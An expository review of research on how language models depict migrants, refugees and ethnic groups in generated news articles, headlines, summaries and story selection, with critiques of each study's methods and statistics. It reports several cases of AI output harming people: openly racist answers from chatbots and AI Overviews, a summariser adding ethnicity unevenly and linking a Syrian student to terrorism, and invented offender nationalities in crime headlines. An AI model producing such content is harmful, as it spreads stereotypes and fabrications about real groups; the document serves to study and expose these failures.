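Coders work from a codebook, which lists the categories and ideally gives rules for applying them. For example, under one rule "danger on the journey" might cover shipwrecks but not police violence. Coders also need a unit of analysis, the piece of text they assign codes to. An article that mentions small boats in six paragraphs counts once if the unit is the whole article and six times if it is the paragraph, so coding by paragraph gives long articles more weight.

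One unit can receive several codes. In one paragraph about Spain, ChatGPT described a "massive arrival" of migrants, mostly from Africa and the Middle East, who risked their lives crossing the Mediterranean in small boats. That paragraph could be coded for arrivals, small boats, danger, place of origin and vague quantities. When two codes apply to the same unit, researchers call it co-occurrence, and they use it to see which ideas appear together.

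Common codes will often meet by chance, though. If a of N paragraphs carry one code and b carry another, and the two are unrelated, the expected number of paragraphs with both is

E = a × b ÷ N

Suppose that 40 of 80 paragraphs mention arrivals and 20 mention boats. We would expect 10 paragraphs to mention both by chance. If 18 do, the lift is 18 ÷ 10, or 1.8.

The counts also depend on who codes the texts, as with the dehumanising metaphors in tweets, so two people normally code at least some of the texts separately and report how well they agree.

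### Fifteen articles about migrants in Spain

Peña Miranda, García-Castillo and Bueno Doral (2024), in *Ética y discurso en la inteligencia artificial periodística*, used this method on news articles from the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. In March 2023, communication students each asked it for a news story about migrants in Spain, with a headline and a suggested image. The researchers kept the prompt as general as possible to avoid steering the model, and collected 15 articles.

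The researchers analyzed the articles by paragraph, counting each headline and image suggestion as a paragraph. Their codebook had ten blocks of topics, divided into 28 themes and 28 subthemes. They took their starting categories from earlier work on migration coverage and revised them as they read. The table gives the number of paragraphs with each code. A dash means the researchers didn't list that code among the main ones for that part of the article.

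| Code | All paragraphs | Headlines (15) | Opening paragraphs (15) | Image suggestions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Migrants" without "people" | 74 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Vague quantity | 46 | 15 | 11 | 8 |
| Arrival in Spain | 45 | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| Emergency care | 25 | 2 | — | 10 |
| Small boats | 23 | — | 5 | 10 |
| Nationality or region of origin | 15 | — | 6 | — |
| Danger or death on the journey | 12 | — | — | — |
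| Detailed quantity | 8 | — | 5 | — |
| "Illegal" | 1 | — | — | — |
| Migrants involved in crime | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the 15 articles mentioned crime. Peña Miranda and colleagues consider this their most striking result, because earlier research had found that Spanish media often associate immigrants with crime and violence. The articles didn't mention race or religion either, and they hardly mentioned age or gender, whereas the Spanish press pays a lot of attention to Muslims and to minors who arrive alone. But 15 articles are too few to show that the model never brings up crime when writing about migrants. If it did so in 18 percent of such articles, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that none of the 15 would mention crime.

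The single use of "illegal" is probably in a paragraph the researchers quote, in which some Spaniards demand stricter measures against "illegal immigration". The article attributes the demand to critics. It also applies the adjective to immigration and not to a person, which the Associated Press's rule would permit.

The articles contained almost no disputed labels apart from "migrants" itself, but their framing was less neutral. Twelve of the 15 headlines were about arrivals, and two of them opened with the same words, "Massive arrival of migrants in Spain". In one of these two, the arrival was also a challenge to the country's capacity to receive people, which presents the newcomers as a problem for the state to cope with. In another article, the massive arrival was "a problem" that needed a coordinated European solution.

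However, the articles were sympathetic on balance. Ten paragraphs referred to a national policy of solidarity with migrants and six to a restrictive one. The migrants were also not always passive. In one article, migrants and activists celebrated a government measure after years of fighting for their rights.

### What the counts can support

Peña Miranda and colleagues argue that vague quantities make migrants seem too numerous to count. "Massive" has that effect, but the category seems to include much milder expressions. The researchers applied the code to eight image suggestions and quote two of them, in which the only quantity is "a group of migrants".

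The vagueness was also partly a good thing. The free ChatGPT of March 2023 couldn't look anything up, and nobody had given it any figures, so an exact number would have been out of date or invented. "Thousands" is better than a made-up total, so the eight detailed quantities are more worrying than the 46 vague ones.

The request for an image also affected the results. Ten of the 23 paragraphs with small boats are image suggestions, as are ten of the 25 about emergency care. One suggested photo shows wet migrants in life jackets on an inflatable raft, with the Red Cross and the Civil Guard meeting them. A landing on a beach is easier to picture than a change in asylum law. Newspapers do print such photos, so counting the suggestions is reasonable, but they are weaker evidence of how the model writes.

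The researchers also report that quantities tended to accompany arrivals. Quantities appeared in 52 paragraphs and arrivals in 45, and 33 paragraphs contained both. This overlap may be mainly because both codes were common. The researchers don't give the total number of paragraphs, which we need to judge the connection, but it must be at least 75 because that many named or described migrants. With 75 paragraphs, we would expect about 31 overlaps by chance (52 × 45 ÷ 75), for a lift (observed overlaps divided by expected) of 1.06. With 100 paragraphs, we would expect about 23, for a lift of 1.4.

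The study's broadest conclusion is that ChatGPT reproduces patterns of the Spanish media. This is plausible, since models are trained on such coverage, but Peña Miranda and colleagues did not code any articles written by people. They compared their counts with other researchers' work on Spanish news, which used different categories and covered different periods. They can therefore say that small boats appear in both ChatGPT's stories and Spanish news, but not whether ChatGPT writes about them more or less than a newspaper does.

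Two of their other points have even less support. They conclude that ChatGPT used terms associated with natural disasters, but the codebook has no category for metaphors, and the passages they quote don't mention waves, floods or avalanches. They criticise Spanish media for leaving out migrants' voices, but they didn't code who speaks in the generated articles, so their counts can't show whether ChatGPT did any better. They also give no figure for agreement between coders.

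### Is "migrants" a pejorative label?

The study's most common code, applied to 74 paragraphs, is for using "migrantes" (migrants) without "personas" (people). Peña Miranda and colleagues list it next to "illegal" in the codebook and argue that leaving out "people" may contribute to a stigmatising view of migrants' legal status. If they are right, ChatGPT used a harmful label in almost every paragraph that mentioned migrants.

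Their view has some merit. A noun can reduce a person to a single fact, and the effect may be stronger in articles that rarely mention anyone's age or gender. A similar concern led the Associated Press to move away from labels.

But the students had asked for a story about "migrantes", and the model repeated their word. The researchers also use "los migrantes" without "personas" in their abstract. Spanish and English name most groups with a plain noun, and calling a group "farmers" or "Spaniards" doesn't imply that its members aren't people. A fairer test would check whether the model added "people" when it named other groups but left it out for migrants.

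"Migrants" can take on a negative meaning from its context, as it did when news outlets and their readers contrasted migrants with "real refugees" from Ukraine. But the word alone doesn't express a negative judgement, so the 74 paragraphs are poor evidence of pejorative labelling. The American survey on "illegal" and "undocumented" also gives little reason to expect a large effect on readers.

### Victims, strivers and rescuers

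Trillo-Domínguez, Olvera-Lobo and Martín-Neira (2026) studied a larger and more recent collection in *Generative AI and migration narratives*. They used GPT-4o to generate 200 narratives about African migration to Spain from 50 systematically varied prompts. They then counted words with Voyant Tools and coded the narratives by hand in NVivo.

The researchers identified four stock characters in the stories: the victim migrant, the resilient migrant, the non-governmental organisation as saviour and the bureaucratic state. The tone was compassionate but paternalistic. When migrants acted for themselves, the stories tended to link this to integration, merit and gratitude.

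Stories about a resilient migrant who works hard and overcomes obstacles seem to make his welcome conditional, even though he looks like the opposite of a demeaning stereotype. If readers should accept a refugee because she learns the language, opens a business and thanks her hosts, they have less reason to accept one who is ill, angry or ordinary, even though the right to asylum doesn't depend on being useful or grateful.

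This evidence is stronger than that from the 15 Spanish articles because a pattern that recurs across 50 prompts is unlikely to come from the wording of a single prompt. But it is further from journalism, since a narrative can invent its characters. Trillo-Domínguez and colleagues also argue that models amplify existing ideas about migration as well as reflecting them. The generated narratives alone can't establish amplification, which would require showing that victims and saviours are more common in them than in human stories on the same subject.

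*Here's How AI Feels About Refugees* (Molnar, 2024) prints in full a ChatGPT story that is an example of the resilient type. Petra Molnar, who studies border technology, asked for a story about refugees who meet surveillance drones and robot dogs at a border. The refugees in the story are "driven by hope and determination". They study the drones' flight patterns, find blind spots and distract the robot dogs with decoys. Some get across, and "welcoming communities" take them in. The story ends with a moral about strength, courage and compassion.

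No refugee in the story has a name, a country or a particular reason for leaving. Only "some" get across, and the reader never learns what happened to the others. Molnar calls this kind of storytelling slightly naïve and not based in reality, which seems fair. But the refugees aren't passive, since they outwit two kinds of machine. The story is also fiction, and Molnar chose the drones and the dogs herself.

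Molnar also asked two image generators what a refugee looks like, and got gaunt Black children and "doe-eyed and vaguely Middle Eastern people waiting to be rescued". A displaced colleague of hers laughed at the pictures and hoped she didn't look like that herself. Molnar's small test produced heroes in the text but victims in the pictures, which is one reason not to treat findings about images as findings about writing.

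### Refugees in Google's answers

Many people will read generated text about refugees without asking for it, because Google now places a summary called an AI Overview above many search results. In *From search to imaginary* (2026), Martins-Rodal and López Bolás examined these summaries in Spanish and images from Google's Gemini 2.5. They used a keyword tool to find 59 questions people type into Google about refugees, and selected the ten with the most monthly searches. In September 2025, they entered each question from Spain, recorded the overview and the first ordinary search result, and asked Gemini for an illustration.

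Google produced an overview for all ten questions except "What are Olympic refugees?" Gemini refused to illustrate a question about people wounded in a Bolivian battle because the event was too violent. The set therefore has nine images, although the article refers several times to ten.

Martins-Rodal and López Bolás found three dominant narratives in the overviews:

- The legal narrative defines refugees through international law.
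- The humanitarian narrative explains that they flee war, persecution and disaster.
- The statistical narrative counts them and places them on a map.

They argue that all this makes refugees look passive and dependent on institutions, and leaves out their decisions, the differences between them, and critical voices. They don't report any insults.

"Dominant" is a strong word for such a small sample. The researchers list two overviews each for the legal and humanitarian narratives. They list three questions for the statistical narrative, but one is the Olympic question, which had no overview. The three overviews on historical questions don't appear under any narrative.

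The questions also explain much of the result. Someone who asks how many refugees there are in Spain wants a number, and "Who are refugees?" is a request for a definition. Google's overview answered the first question with a figure of more than 211,000, mainly Ukrainians, and added that Spain received 167,366 asylum applications in 2024. The researchers object that this reduces refugees to numbers and national borders, but a refugee's life story would be a worse answer to either question.

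For five of the nine overviews, the main source recorded was a UN agency or an aid organisation. The UN refugee agency was the main source for two, and its counterpart for Palestinian refugees, the Spanish refugee charity CEAR and the charity Educo were the main source for one each. Wikipedia was the main source for three more. Aid organisations write about needs, rights and emergencies as part of their work, so a summary of their pages will probably also describe refugees who need help and institutions that provide it. This could be one origin of the saviour figure, at least in tools that search the web before answering.

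The images had a clearer slant than the text. The faces were always grim, nearly every picture showed families with children, and landscapes without a specific setting looked like disaster films. The exception was the picture for "Who takes in Spanish refugees?", which the researchers describe as benevolent and even elegant. Google connected that question with the Republicans who went into exile after losing the Spanish Civil War. So the word "refugee" didn't always produce a scene of misery, and the misery was absent when the refugees were Spaniards. However, this is a single image, and its question was about who received the refugees, not what they fled.

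### Loaded questions and hostile answers

*Generative AI Systems and the Risk of Polarizing Narratives About Migration Phenomena* (2024), from Italy's National Research Council, concludes that ChatGPT's answers to questions about migration from Africa to Europe contained no bias. The researchers often worded the questions in ways that invited a hostile answer, asking, for example, whether migrants bring diseases and whether the migrants "who have invaded Europe" might Islamise it. ChatGPT stressed that the subject was complex, recommended relying on data, and flagged a couple of the questions as possible breaches of its usage policies.

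These weren't ordinary requests, and ChatGPT did well not to accept their premises. But what counts as bias depends on the reader. The Italian researchers note without concern that every answer contained the word "integration". Trillo-Domínguez and colleagues, reading GPT-4o's stories, treat the expectation that migrants will integrate as part of the problem. Which view a reader accepts will depend on whether they consider integration an obvious goal or think it puts the whole burden on newcomers, and counting words can't settle that.

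Journalists found much worse in August 2026. *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* (Tangermann and Christian, 2026) reported openly racist answers from Google's AI Overviews. Days later, the French news site Next repeated and extended a comedian's test of Google's summaries. The resulting article, *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude* (Saliou, 2026), reported racist biases concerning Algerians and Roma in Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude.

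These tests don't show how often such answers occur, and they concern advice, not news. A question about being alone with members of an ethnic group also practically invites a generalisation, unlike a request for an article. Even so, the tests involved products that the public was using in 2026, and they show that current models' output can be worse than pitying. ChatGPT will also write angrier stories on request. *Automating victimhood in rage baits* (Ghosal, 2026) examines stories about migrants that ChatGPT wrote in English and Bengali as rage bait, meaning text designed to make readers angry.

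### Stereotype or subject?

Giving migrants the role of victim and the fate of being rescued by the Red Cross counts as stereotyping if the models do so because the characters are migrants. The obvious objection is that the pattern comes from the prompts. Refugees are by definition people who have fled persecution, and a story about crossing a guarded border will contain danger because of its subject.

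The reply works well for Google's definitions and Molnar's drones. It is weaker for the 15 Spanish articles, because a request about "migrants in Spain" could have led to a story about nurses, fruit pickers, students or people buying a flat. Only six paragraphs dealt with integration into work or culture, compared with 45 about arrival. "Africans" appeared in eight paragraphs and Morocco in seven. No Latin American country appeared in more than two, although Spain has large Latin American communities, whose members seldom arrive by small boat.

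Even when the story is about a boat journey, a model could write accurately about the same people from different perspectives. *Polarised Narratives on Migration* (Indelicato, 2025) contrasts two perspectives on migration from Africa to the Canary Islands. From the European perspective, it is a crisis, and the focus is on security and pressure on services. From the African perspective, moving back and forth for work is a legitimate strategy, and the emphasis is on resilience, training and youth.

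The models may well have learned this pattern from what people have published, but that doesn't make it less of a stereotype. The Migration Policy Institute's *Visual Portrayals of Migrants as Threats or Victims Are Reductive* describes two dominant themes in human-made images of refugees and irregular migrants, threat and humanitarian misery. Hart's *Using Generative AI to Investigate the Multimodal Representation of Refugees and Migrants* uses 144 generated images to diagnose how the internet depicts these groups. If the models' stories mostly leave out the threat and keep the misery, they are kinder than much of what the models learned from, though not necessarily more varied.

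Some of the sameness in these stories may have nothing to do with migrants. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) found homogeneous plots as well as cultural stereotypes in fiction by GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. If a chatbot's stories about other people, such as plumbers or pensioners, also feature hardship, hope and a moral, its resilient refugees are partly a product of its usual style.

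The best evidence against that explanation comes from stories that didn't have to be about migration. *Marked Personas* (2023) examined 30 model-generated stories for each of 15 combinations of gender and ethnicity. Words such as "determined", "dreams" and "worked hard" were distinctive of stories about minority groups, especially women of colour. Apart from explicit descriptions of the characters, the distinctive words for the majority groups were neutral ones such as "town" and "shop". The model therefore emphasised resilience more in stories about minority groups, and the subject of the stories can't explain the difference.

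None of the studies of migrants made a comparison like that. A researcher could ask for a news story about rising rents in which one tenant was born in Morocco and another in Madrid, then swap their birthplaces and ask again. If the model regularly gave the Moroccan-born tenant a dangerous journey, help from a charity worker and a final quote expressing gratitude, while the tenant born in Madrid only complained about the landlord, that would be a stereotype.

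## Headlines and story selection

Newsrooms also use language models for smaller tasks than writing whole stories, such as suggesting headlines, summarising articles or finding leads for reporters. The model is given the facts for these tasks, so it doesn't need to invent details such as a boat journey or a grateful refugee. Its output still determines which facts are mentioned and whether a false claim reaches readers with a correction.

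Headline writing and story selection need their own tests. A headline is too short for the counts and tone scores that researchers use on full articles, and its worst fault may be a missing word, such as "false". Many people also read only the headline. In one respect, these tasks are easier to judge than full articles generated from headlines, because the model has the same facts as the journalist, so researchers can check how it used them.

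### Headlines about a false claim

In a televised debate in September 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating local people's pets, and the moderators quickly corrected him. For the case study in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, Raman, Chabot and Popken collected 14 news articles about the claim and its aftermath from outlets as different as the BBC, Fox News, Russia Today and The Haitian Times. They had five models write new headlines for the articles: Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. They also tried xAI's Grok, but its headlines were rarely coherent.

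All 12 prompts were ordinary requests for a headline, and none told the model to check facts. The shortest was "Write a headline for this news article". The others asked for a headline that was in AP style, summarised the article, or was "clear, unbiased" or "factual, informative", in various combinations.

The researchers sorted the headlines by whether and how they corrected the claim that Haitian migrants in Ohio were eating pets. Explicit corrections called the claim false, as in "Trump falsely claims immigrants are eating pets in US". Implicit corrections cast doubt on it less directly, as in "Ohio Leaders Deny Claims of Haitian Migrants Eating Pets". The remaining headlines, such as "Trump Renews Claim Haitian Migrants in Ohio Are Eating Pets", had no correction. Across the five models, 53.3 percent of headlines had an explicit correction, 28.2 percent an implicit one and 18.5 percent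 none.

Some uncorrected headlines are harmless. One of the study's examples, about another Ohio town, is "Findlay Mayor Says City Managing Growing Haitian Population Amid Springfield Controversy". It doesn't mention pets, so it has nothing to correct. If the models wrote the same number of headlines for each article, each article supplied about 7 percent of the total. If most of the headlines for the Findlay article were like this one, that article alone would account for over a third of the uncorrected headlines.

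Of the 14 published headlines, six or seven call the claim false outright by the study's definitions. Four (29 percent) contain no correction, including Fox's "Focus group reacts to Trump claim that migrants are 'eating the dogs'", which is a higher share than for any of the models. With so few headlines this figure is rough, but it gives no reason to think that the models corrected the claim less often than journalists did. The task was also fairly easy. Ten of the published headlines already discredited the claim, so the articles beneath them presumably did too, and the models mostly had to keep an existing correction. A rumour that nobody had yet checked would be a harder test.

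Models sometimes changed the frame of a story when they generated a headline. The Columbus Dispatch, a local newspaper, ran the headline "Springfield Haitians, other residents respond to being at center of immigration debate". One generated version was "Trump's Unsubstantiated Claims About Haitian Immigrants Spark Controversy in Springfield". The researchers classify this as a flip in political slant, which happened in only 0.2 percent of cases. The new headline is more critical of Trump, but it also stops presenting Haitians as people who respond and mentions them only as the subject of his claims, a change that a left-right measure can't detect.

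### Misleading rates among failures

Raman and colleagues also checked how often the uncorrected headlines named the group's ethnicity, since a false accusation does more damage when readers learn whom to blame. Claude had the highest rate, at 72.8 percent, and the researchers single it out for this. But Claude also left few headlines uncorrected, and a reader's chance of meeting a headline with both problems depends on both rates:

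share of all headlines = share uncorrected × share of uncorrected headlines that name ethnicity

For Claude, this is 0.138 × 0.728, or about 10 percent. The table shows the same calculation for each model. The last column is the estimated share of all the model's headlines, corrected or not, that named ethnicity.

| Model | Explicit correction | No correction | Ethnicity named, among uncorrected | Uncorrected and ethnicity named, among all | Ethnicity named, among all |
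|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65.8% | 13.8% | 72.8% | 10.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.0% | 17.7% | 71.8% | 12.7% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 12.8% | 51.9% | 6.6% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.3% | 23.3% | 62.9% | 14.7% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.2% | 24.8% | 69.1% | 17.1% | 82% |

Claude goes from worst to second best, behind GPT-4o. Llama is the worst because it left the claim uncorrected most often, although Gemini explicitly corrected it least often.

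The last column is calculated from another of the study's results. Only two of the 14 published headlines (14 percent) named Haitians, and the models named them 58 to 69 percentage points more often, which gives rates of 73 to 83 percent. Every model therefore named Haitians less often in headlines that didn't correct the claim than in its headlines overall. As the researchers write, Claude often emphasised the targeted group when it failed to correct the claim, but it emphasised the group even more when it did correct it.

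It is less clear whether the extra naming is a problem. The New York Times referred to a "False Claim About Immigrants", while one generated headline included "Baseless Claim of Haitian Immigrants Eating Pets in Ohio". The generated version identifies the target, but it also puts "Haitian immigrants" next to "eating pets", which may be what someone scrolling past remembers. Raman and colleagues see a risk either way, since removing "Haitian" can hide the racial side of the accusation and repeating it can strengthen the association.

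These figures are approximate. Two of the researchers labelled 120 generated headlines by hand, with good agreement (0.80), and used a keyword program to label the rest. The program matched the human labels 78.6 percent of the time, so about one label in five was wrong. That accuracy covers all the labels, from corrections to mentions of immigration status, and the error for corrections alone could be larger or smaller. The difference between Claude's 13.8 percent and GPT-4o's 12.8 percent is far too small to matter. Llama's rate is nearly double theirs, which is more likely to reflect a real difference.

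The headlines also all concern one claim, in English, about one group. The claim was notorious and unusually easy to dismiss, so a model that handles it well might still repeat a police officer's dubious statistic about Roma. Newer models have replaced all five of those tested, so a newsroom can't rely on the ranking to choose a model now.

### Ethnicity in summaries

A stricter way to test what a model leaves out is to change only a person's ethnicity. The non-profit AI Forensics did this with the small model that summarises text on Apple's phones and computers. According to its report *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), the model mentioned ethnicity in 53 percent of its summaries when the protagonist of a news story was White and in 64 percent when the protagonist was Black. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* gives 86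 percent for Hispanic protagonists and 89 percent for Asian protagonists, the other two groups.

The researchers wrote 200 invented stories in four versions each and had the model summarise every version ten times, for 8,000 summaries. Because the versions shared the same plot, the subject of the stories can't explain the gap, as it might in the studies of migrants in Spain. The problem is that the model kept ethnicity inconsistently, which makes being White seem normal and being Asian seem newsworthy. Keeping it isn't wrong in itself, since the story did mention it. Journalists rarely write "a white man" unless race matters to the story, so the White versions were a little artificial, and a model trained on journalists' work could easily learn to cut the word "white".

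In another test, AI Forensics gave the model 900 short scenarios that did not make clear which of two people a detail applied to. The model wrongly picked one of them in 15 percent of cases, and 72 percent of those answers followed a stereotype, or about 11 percent of all cases. A Google model a third of the size picked one in only 6 percent of cases, and 59 percent of those answers followed a stereotype, or about 3.5 percent of all cases. Random guesses would follow the stereotype about half the time. In one summary that The Decoder describes, the first model linked a Syrian student to terrorism, although the source text did not.

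These examples weren't news stories, and Apple had already turned off summaries for news apps in 2025 after some of them attributed false reports to the BBC and the New York Times. But the examples show that a summariser can add a stereotype as well as keep or drop a label. It can also add a nationality. *AdvSumm* (2025), a study of how to reduce bias in summaries, uses a test in which researchers replace the name in a biographical article with one typical of another country and change nothing else. If the summary then gives a nationality that matches the new name, the model has made it up. In a newsroom, a model that does this could describe a suspect born in Cologne as Turkish because of his surname.

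### A thousand crime headlines

A mention of origin can do the most damage in crime stories. In *La era del sensacionalismo artificial*, Melero-Lázaro, García-Ull and Rodríguez-Cárcela (2025) asked an unspecified version of ChatGPT for 1,000 headlines in Spanish about crimes or accidents, without any racial or gender bias. They then told ChatGPT to pick 100 headlines at random for each of two coders, so the coders examined 200 at most. They left the choice to ChatGPT to keep the sample neutral, but a chatbot can't reliably select at random and may favour the headlines that seem most typical or most striking.

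Some headlines identified alleged offenders, victims and other people involved as "African", "Chinese", "Spanish", "African American" or "Mexican". Melero-Lázaro and colleagues treat this as evidence of implicit bias, but the mentions alone don't establish it. The researchers don't report which groups appeared as offenders and which as victims, so the headlines could have portrayed Africans mainly as criminals, mainly as victims, or as both in the same proportion as Spaniards.

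The headlines show a different problem, because ChatGPT had no real case to report and invented the offender's origin along with the offence. The number of headlines requested may be part of the reason. A model writing 1,000 different headlines about robberies and car crashes has to vary the details, and nationality is easy to vary. Asking for three headlines about a particular robbery might produce no nationalities. "African American" is also an odd label for a Spanish crime page, and may come from American news in the model's training text.

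The researchers also found the headlines sensational. Most were about crimes, often murders and robberies, and many contained something bizarre, such as a traffic accident involving a drone. They consider this confirmation that ChatGPT is more sensationalist than human journalists. But they had asked for crimes and accidents, and they didn't code any headlines written by people. Their introduction describes a long tradition of sensational crime reporting in Spain, and the study doesn't show whether ChatGPT is more or less restrained than that tradition.

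### Choosing which missing people to cover

Editors' choices of which stories to cover affect minorities before anyone writes a headline. News organisations could use a model for part of this work. Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, built a system that reads trade publications every day and suggests stories. It extracted relevant leads well, and its newsworthiness ratings came within one point of the experts' up to 92 percent of the time. It struggled with finer judgements that require knowing a reporter's beat.

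Missing-person cases are a revealing test of story selection because human editors have a poor record with them. They have covered missing white women and girls more heavily than other missing people, a pattern the journalist Gwen Ifill named "missing white woman syndrome." In *Exploring the News Judgment of Large Language Models*, Long, McCray and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have the same preference. They told eight models to act as an assignment editor, the person who sends reporters out on stories, at a newspaper in Charlotte, Minneapolis or Phoenix. In each trial, the model received 20 invented missing-person cases and chose a fixed number, such as two or five, for in-depth coverage.

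The researchers assigned race and gender to the cases at random, so the same runaway teenager could be Black in one trial and white in the next. Over many trials, this separates the effect of race from everything else about a case. They indicated the person's race with a label, a name typical of that race, or both.

With labels, seven of the eight models chose Black people substantially more often than white people. GPT-4o did so by about two to one. The eighth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, chose the two groups almost equally. When the cases also included Latino and Asian people, the models usually chose Black people most often, then Latino people, then white people, and Asian people least.

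With names alone, the preference mostly disappeared. GPT-4o and Mistral Large still chose people with typically Black names somewhat more often, while Llama 3.1, which had strongly preferred Black people when cases had labels, showed a very slight preference in the opposite direction. The preference came back when a case had both a name and a label, so the label seems to cause most of it. The names may also have been a weak signal, because Long and colleagues left out those that people associate with the most disadvantaged backgrounds.

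This reverses the racial pattern of missing white woman syndrome, though the models did favour women and girls, who made up about 60 percent of their choices. Long and colleagues suggest that preference training may have overcorrected for older biases. They also consider that the models may have picked up recent public concern about racial disparities, or may associate Black people with greater danger. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and asking the models for their reasons wouldn't help much, because a model can produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its choice.

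Whether these choices involve stereotyping depends on the explanation. If the models choose Black people to make up for past neglect, the result may be unfair to a missing Asian man, but it doesn't demean anyone. If they choose them because "Black" suggests someone in danger, the choice rests on a stereotype, even though it brings Black people more attention. Repeating the experiment with crime suspects could tell us more. An editor trying to make up for past neglect would be unlikely to choose more stories about Black suspects, but a model that gives more weight to any story with the word "Black" in it might.

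The models also differed in ways unrelated to race. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose children about 75 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini, and GPT-4o almost never chose elderly people. Hints of foul play often attract human editors but made little difference to any model's choices. No human editors chose from the same lists, so the comparison with journalists relies on earlier research about real coverage.

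Long and colleagues tried many versions of the instructions, but the results hardly changed. In a later poster, they tested newer models and told some to treat people equally, promote social justice or follow journalistic principles. Most models still preferred Black people, but this time the instructions affected how strong the preference was.

### When naming a group informs and when it stigmatises

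Relevance, the standard in journalists' codes, is a better way to judge mentions of ethnicity in headlines than counting them, because a count can't show which ones should have been left out. The codes differ, however, in how they define relevance.

In Britain, the Editors' Code of Practice (2026) forbids giving details of a person's race, colour or religion "unless genuinely relevant to the story". Glover's *How Clause 12 (Discrimination) works* explains how the press regulator IPSO applies the rule. In 2018 IPSO upheld a complaint against The Argus, a local newspaper, which had repeatedly mentioned, including in the headline, that a man guilty of possessing indecent images of children was an amputee. Readers of such coverage may start to connect the characteristic with the crime, and the same reasoning applies to race.

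The British rule protects individuals but not groups. A headline about what "Haitian migrants" supposedly eat identifies no particular person, so the rule probably wouldn't cover it, however damaging it was. A complaint would have to rely on the separate rule about accuracy. The British rule also doesn't list nationality, although a nationality can suggest a race.

The German press council, Deutscher Presserat, gives editors more detailed guidance on crime reporting in its *Praxis-Leitsätze Richtlinie 12.1 des Pressekodex*. They should normally leave out a suspect's membership of a minority unless there is a justified public interest in it that goes beyond readers' curiosity. Reasons to mention it can include an exceptionally serious crime, such as terrorism or murder, or a suspect's life story that bears on the offence. Reasons against include using the group as a stylistic device and giving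 it undue prominence, for example by putting it in the headline.

In 2021, the German Press Council reprimanded the Ludwigsburger Kreiszeitung for its report on a stalking trial, headlined "Verliebter Afghane vor Gericht" ("Afghan in love on trial"). The council found that mentioning the man's origin did not help readers understand the case and could stir up racist prejudice (Deutscher Presserat, 2021). The headline contains no insult, and "Afghan" may have been accurate.

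Leaving out a suspect's origin also draws criticism. According to the introduction to the study of crime headlines, the media tend to censor themselves by omitting the attackers' nationality when irregular immigrants take part in gang rapes. Readers who suspect this may assume that a suspect is an immigrant whenever a report doesn't mention origin. The German guidance partly answers this criticism by letting editors name the group in very serious cases, but it leaves the decision to their judgement. Two careful editors could disagree about the same robbery, so researchers who score a model on relevance should expect human raters to disagree too.

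The German Press Council's *Klare Kriterien zur Nationalitäten-Nennung von Straftätern* (2019) reminded editors that they must still decide for themselves whether to publish a nationality the police have given. Since 2025 the council's code, the *Pressekodex*, has also made publishers responsible for artificially generated content. If a model accurately summarises a police statement about a shoplifter as "Romanian arrested for theft", a German newspaper that publishes the headline could still break the code.

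In the United States, the Associated Press gave similar guidance in 2019, when it added a warning that race is often "an irrelevant factor" (Poynter, 2019). Half the Springfield prompts asked for AP style, but ethnicity was relevant to this story because Trump had accused Haitians. Naming them informs readers when the headline also makes clear that the accusation is false. By that standard, most of the extra mentions in the generated headlines are defensible. The more worrying headlines are among the 7 to 17 percent that named Haitians without a correction, though some of those, like the one about Findlay, didn't repeat the accusation.

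Apple's summaries do worse by the same standard. The Asian and White versions of the stories had the same plots, so ethnicity can't have been more relevant in the Asian ones. Origin couldn't have been relevant to the invented crime headlines, because no suspect existed.

Missing people are an exception to the usual caution about mentioning race, because a description can help someone recognise them. RTDNA's *Guidelines for Racial Identification*, written for American broadcast journalists and updated in February 2026, allow newsrooms to pass on racial descriptions in official emergency alerts exactly as police give them. The Diversity Style Guide's *race* entry accepts skin colour in a highly detailed description of a wanted suspect, but not in a vague one that could fit thousands of people. Both guides concern what to publish. A missing woman's race may belong in the appeal for information,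 but it isn't a reason to choose her case over someone else's.

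## Stereotypes that appear only across many texts

*The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* (2024) reports that chatbots from 2023 made Maria the struggling student in about 93 percent of 13,346 stories. An editor who read only one of those stories would have had no reason to suspect the pattern, because few readers would object to a single story in which a student called Maria falls behind and a classmate helps her.

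*Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026) points out that a model can misrepresent a culture even when no individual output is factually wrong. A fact-checker wouldn't notice this kind of bias. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026), a study of older characters, notes that earlier research found it in the roles, abilities and agency that models give people.

Researchers need many texts to tell such a pattern from chance. Suppose one character in ten is poor in a model's stories overall, but one in five in its stories about Somalis. In 36 stories about Somalis, about seven characters would be poor instead of the expected three or four, and chance alone would produce seven or more about 6 percent of the time. In 360 stories, 72 characters would be poor instead of 36, which would almost never happen by chance.

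### Words that set one group apart

An early method is to find the words that distinguish descriptions of one group from those of another. For *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 short self-portraits from prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The prompts covered 15 combinations of ethnicity and gender, and each model wrote 90 portraits for each combination.

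The title refers to an idea from linguistics. People tend to mention a characteristic when it departs from what they assume, so American texts often label a Black lawyer as Black but rarely label a White lawyer as White. The researchers therefore took White people and men as the unmarked defaults. For every word, they calculated

z = (log-odds of the word in the group's portraits − log-odds in the default group's portraits) ÷ standard error

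A word's odds are the number of times it occurs divided by the number of times all other words occur. The researchers first adjusted the counts using the word's frequency in the rest of the collection, which stops rare words from looking distinctive by chance. They kept words with a z-score above 1.96. To count as distinctive of Asian women, a word had to pass this threshold in two comparisons, one with the portraits of White people and one with those of men.

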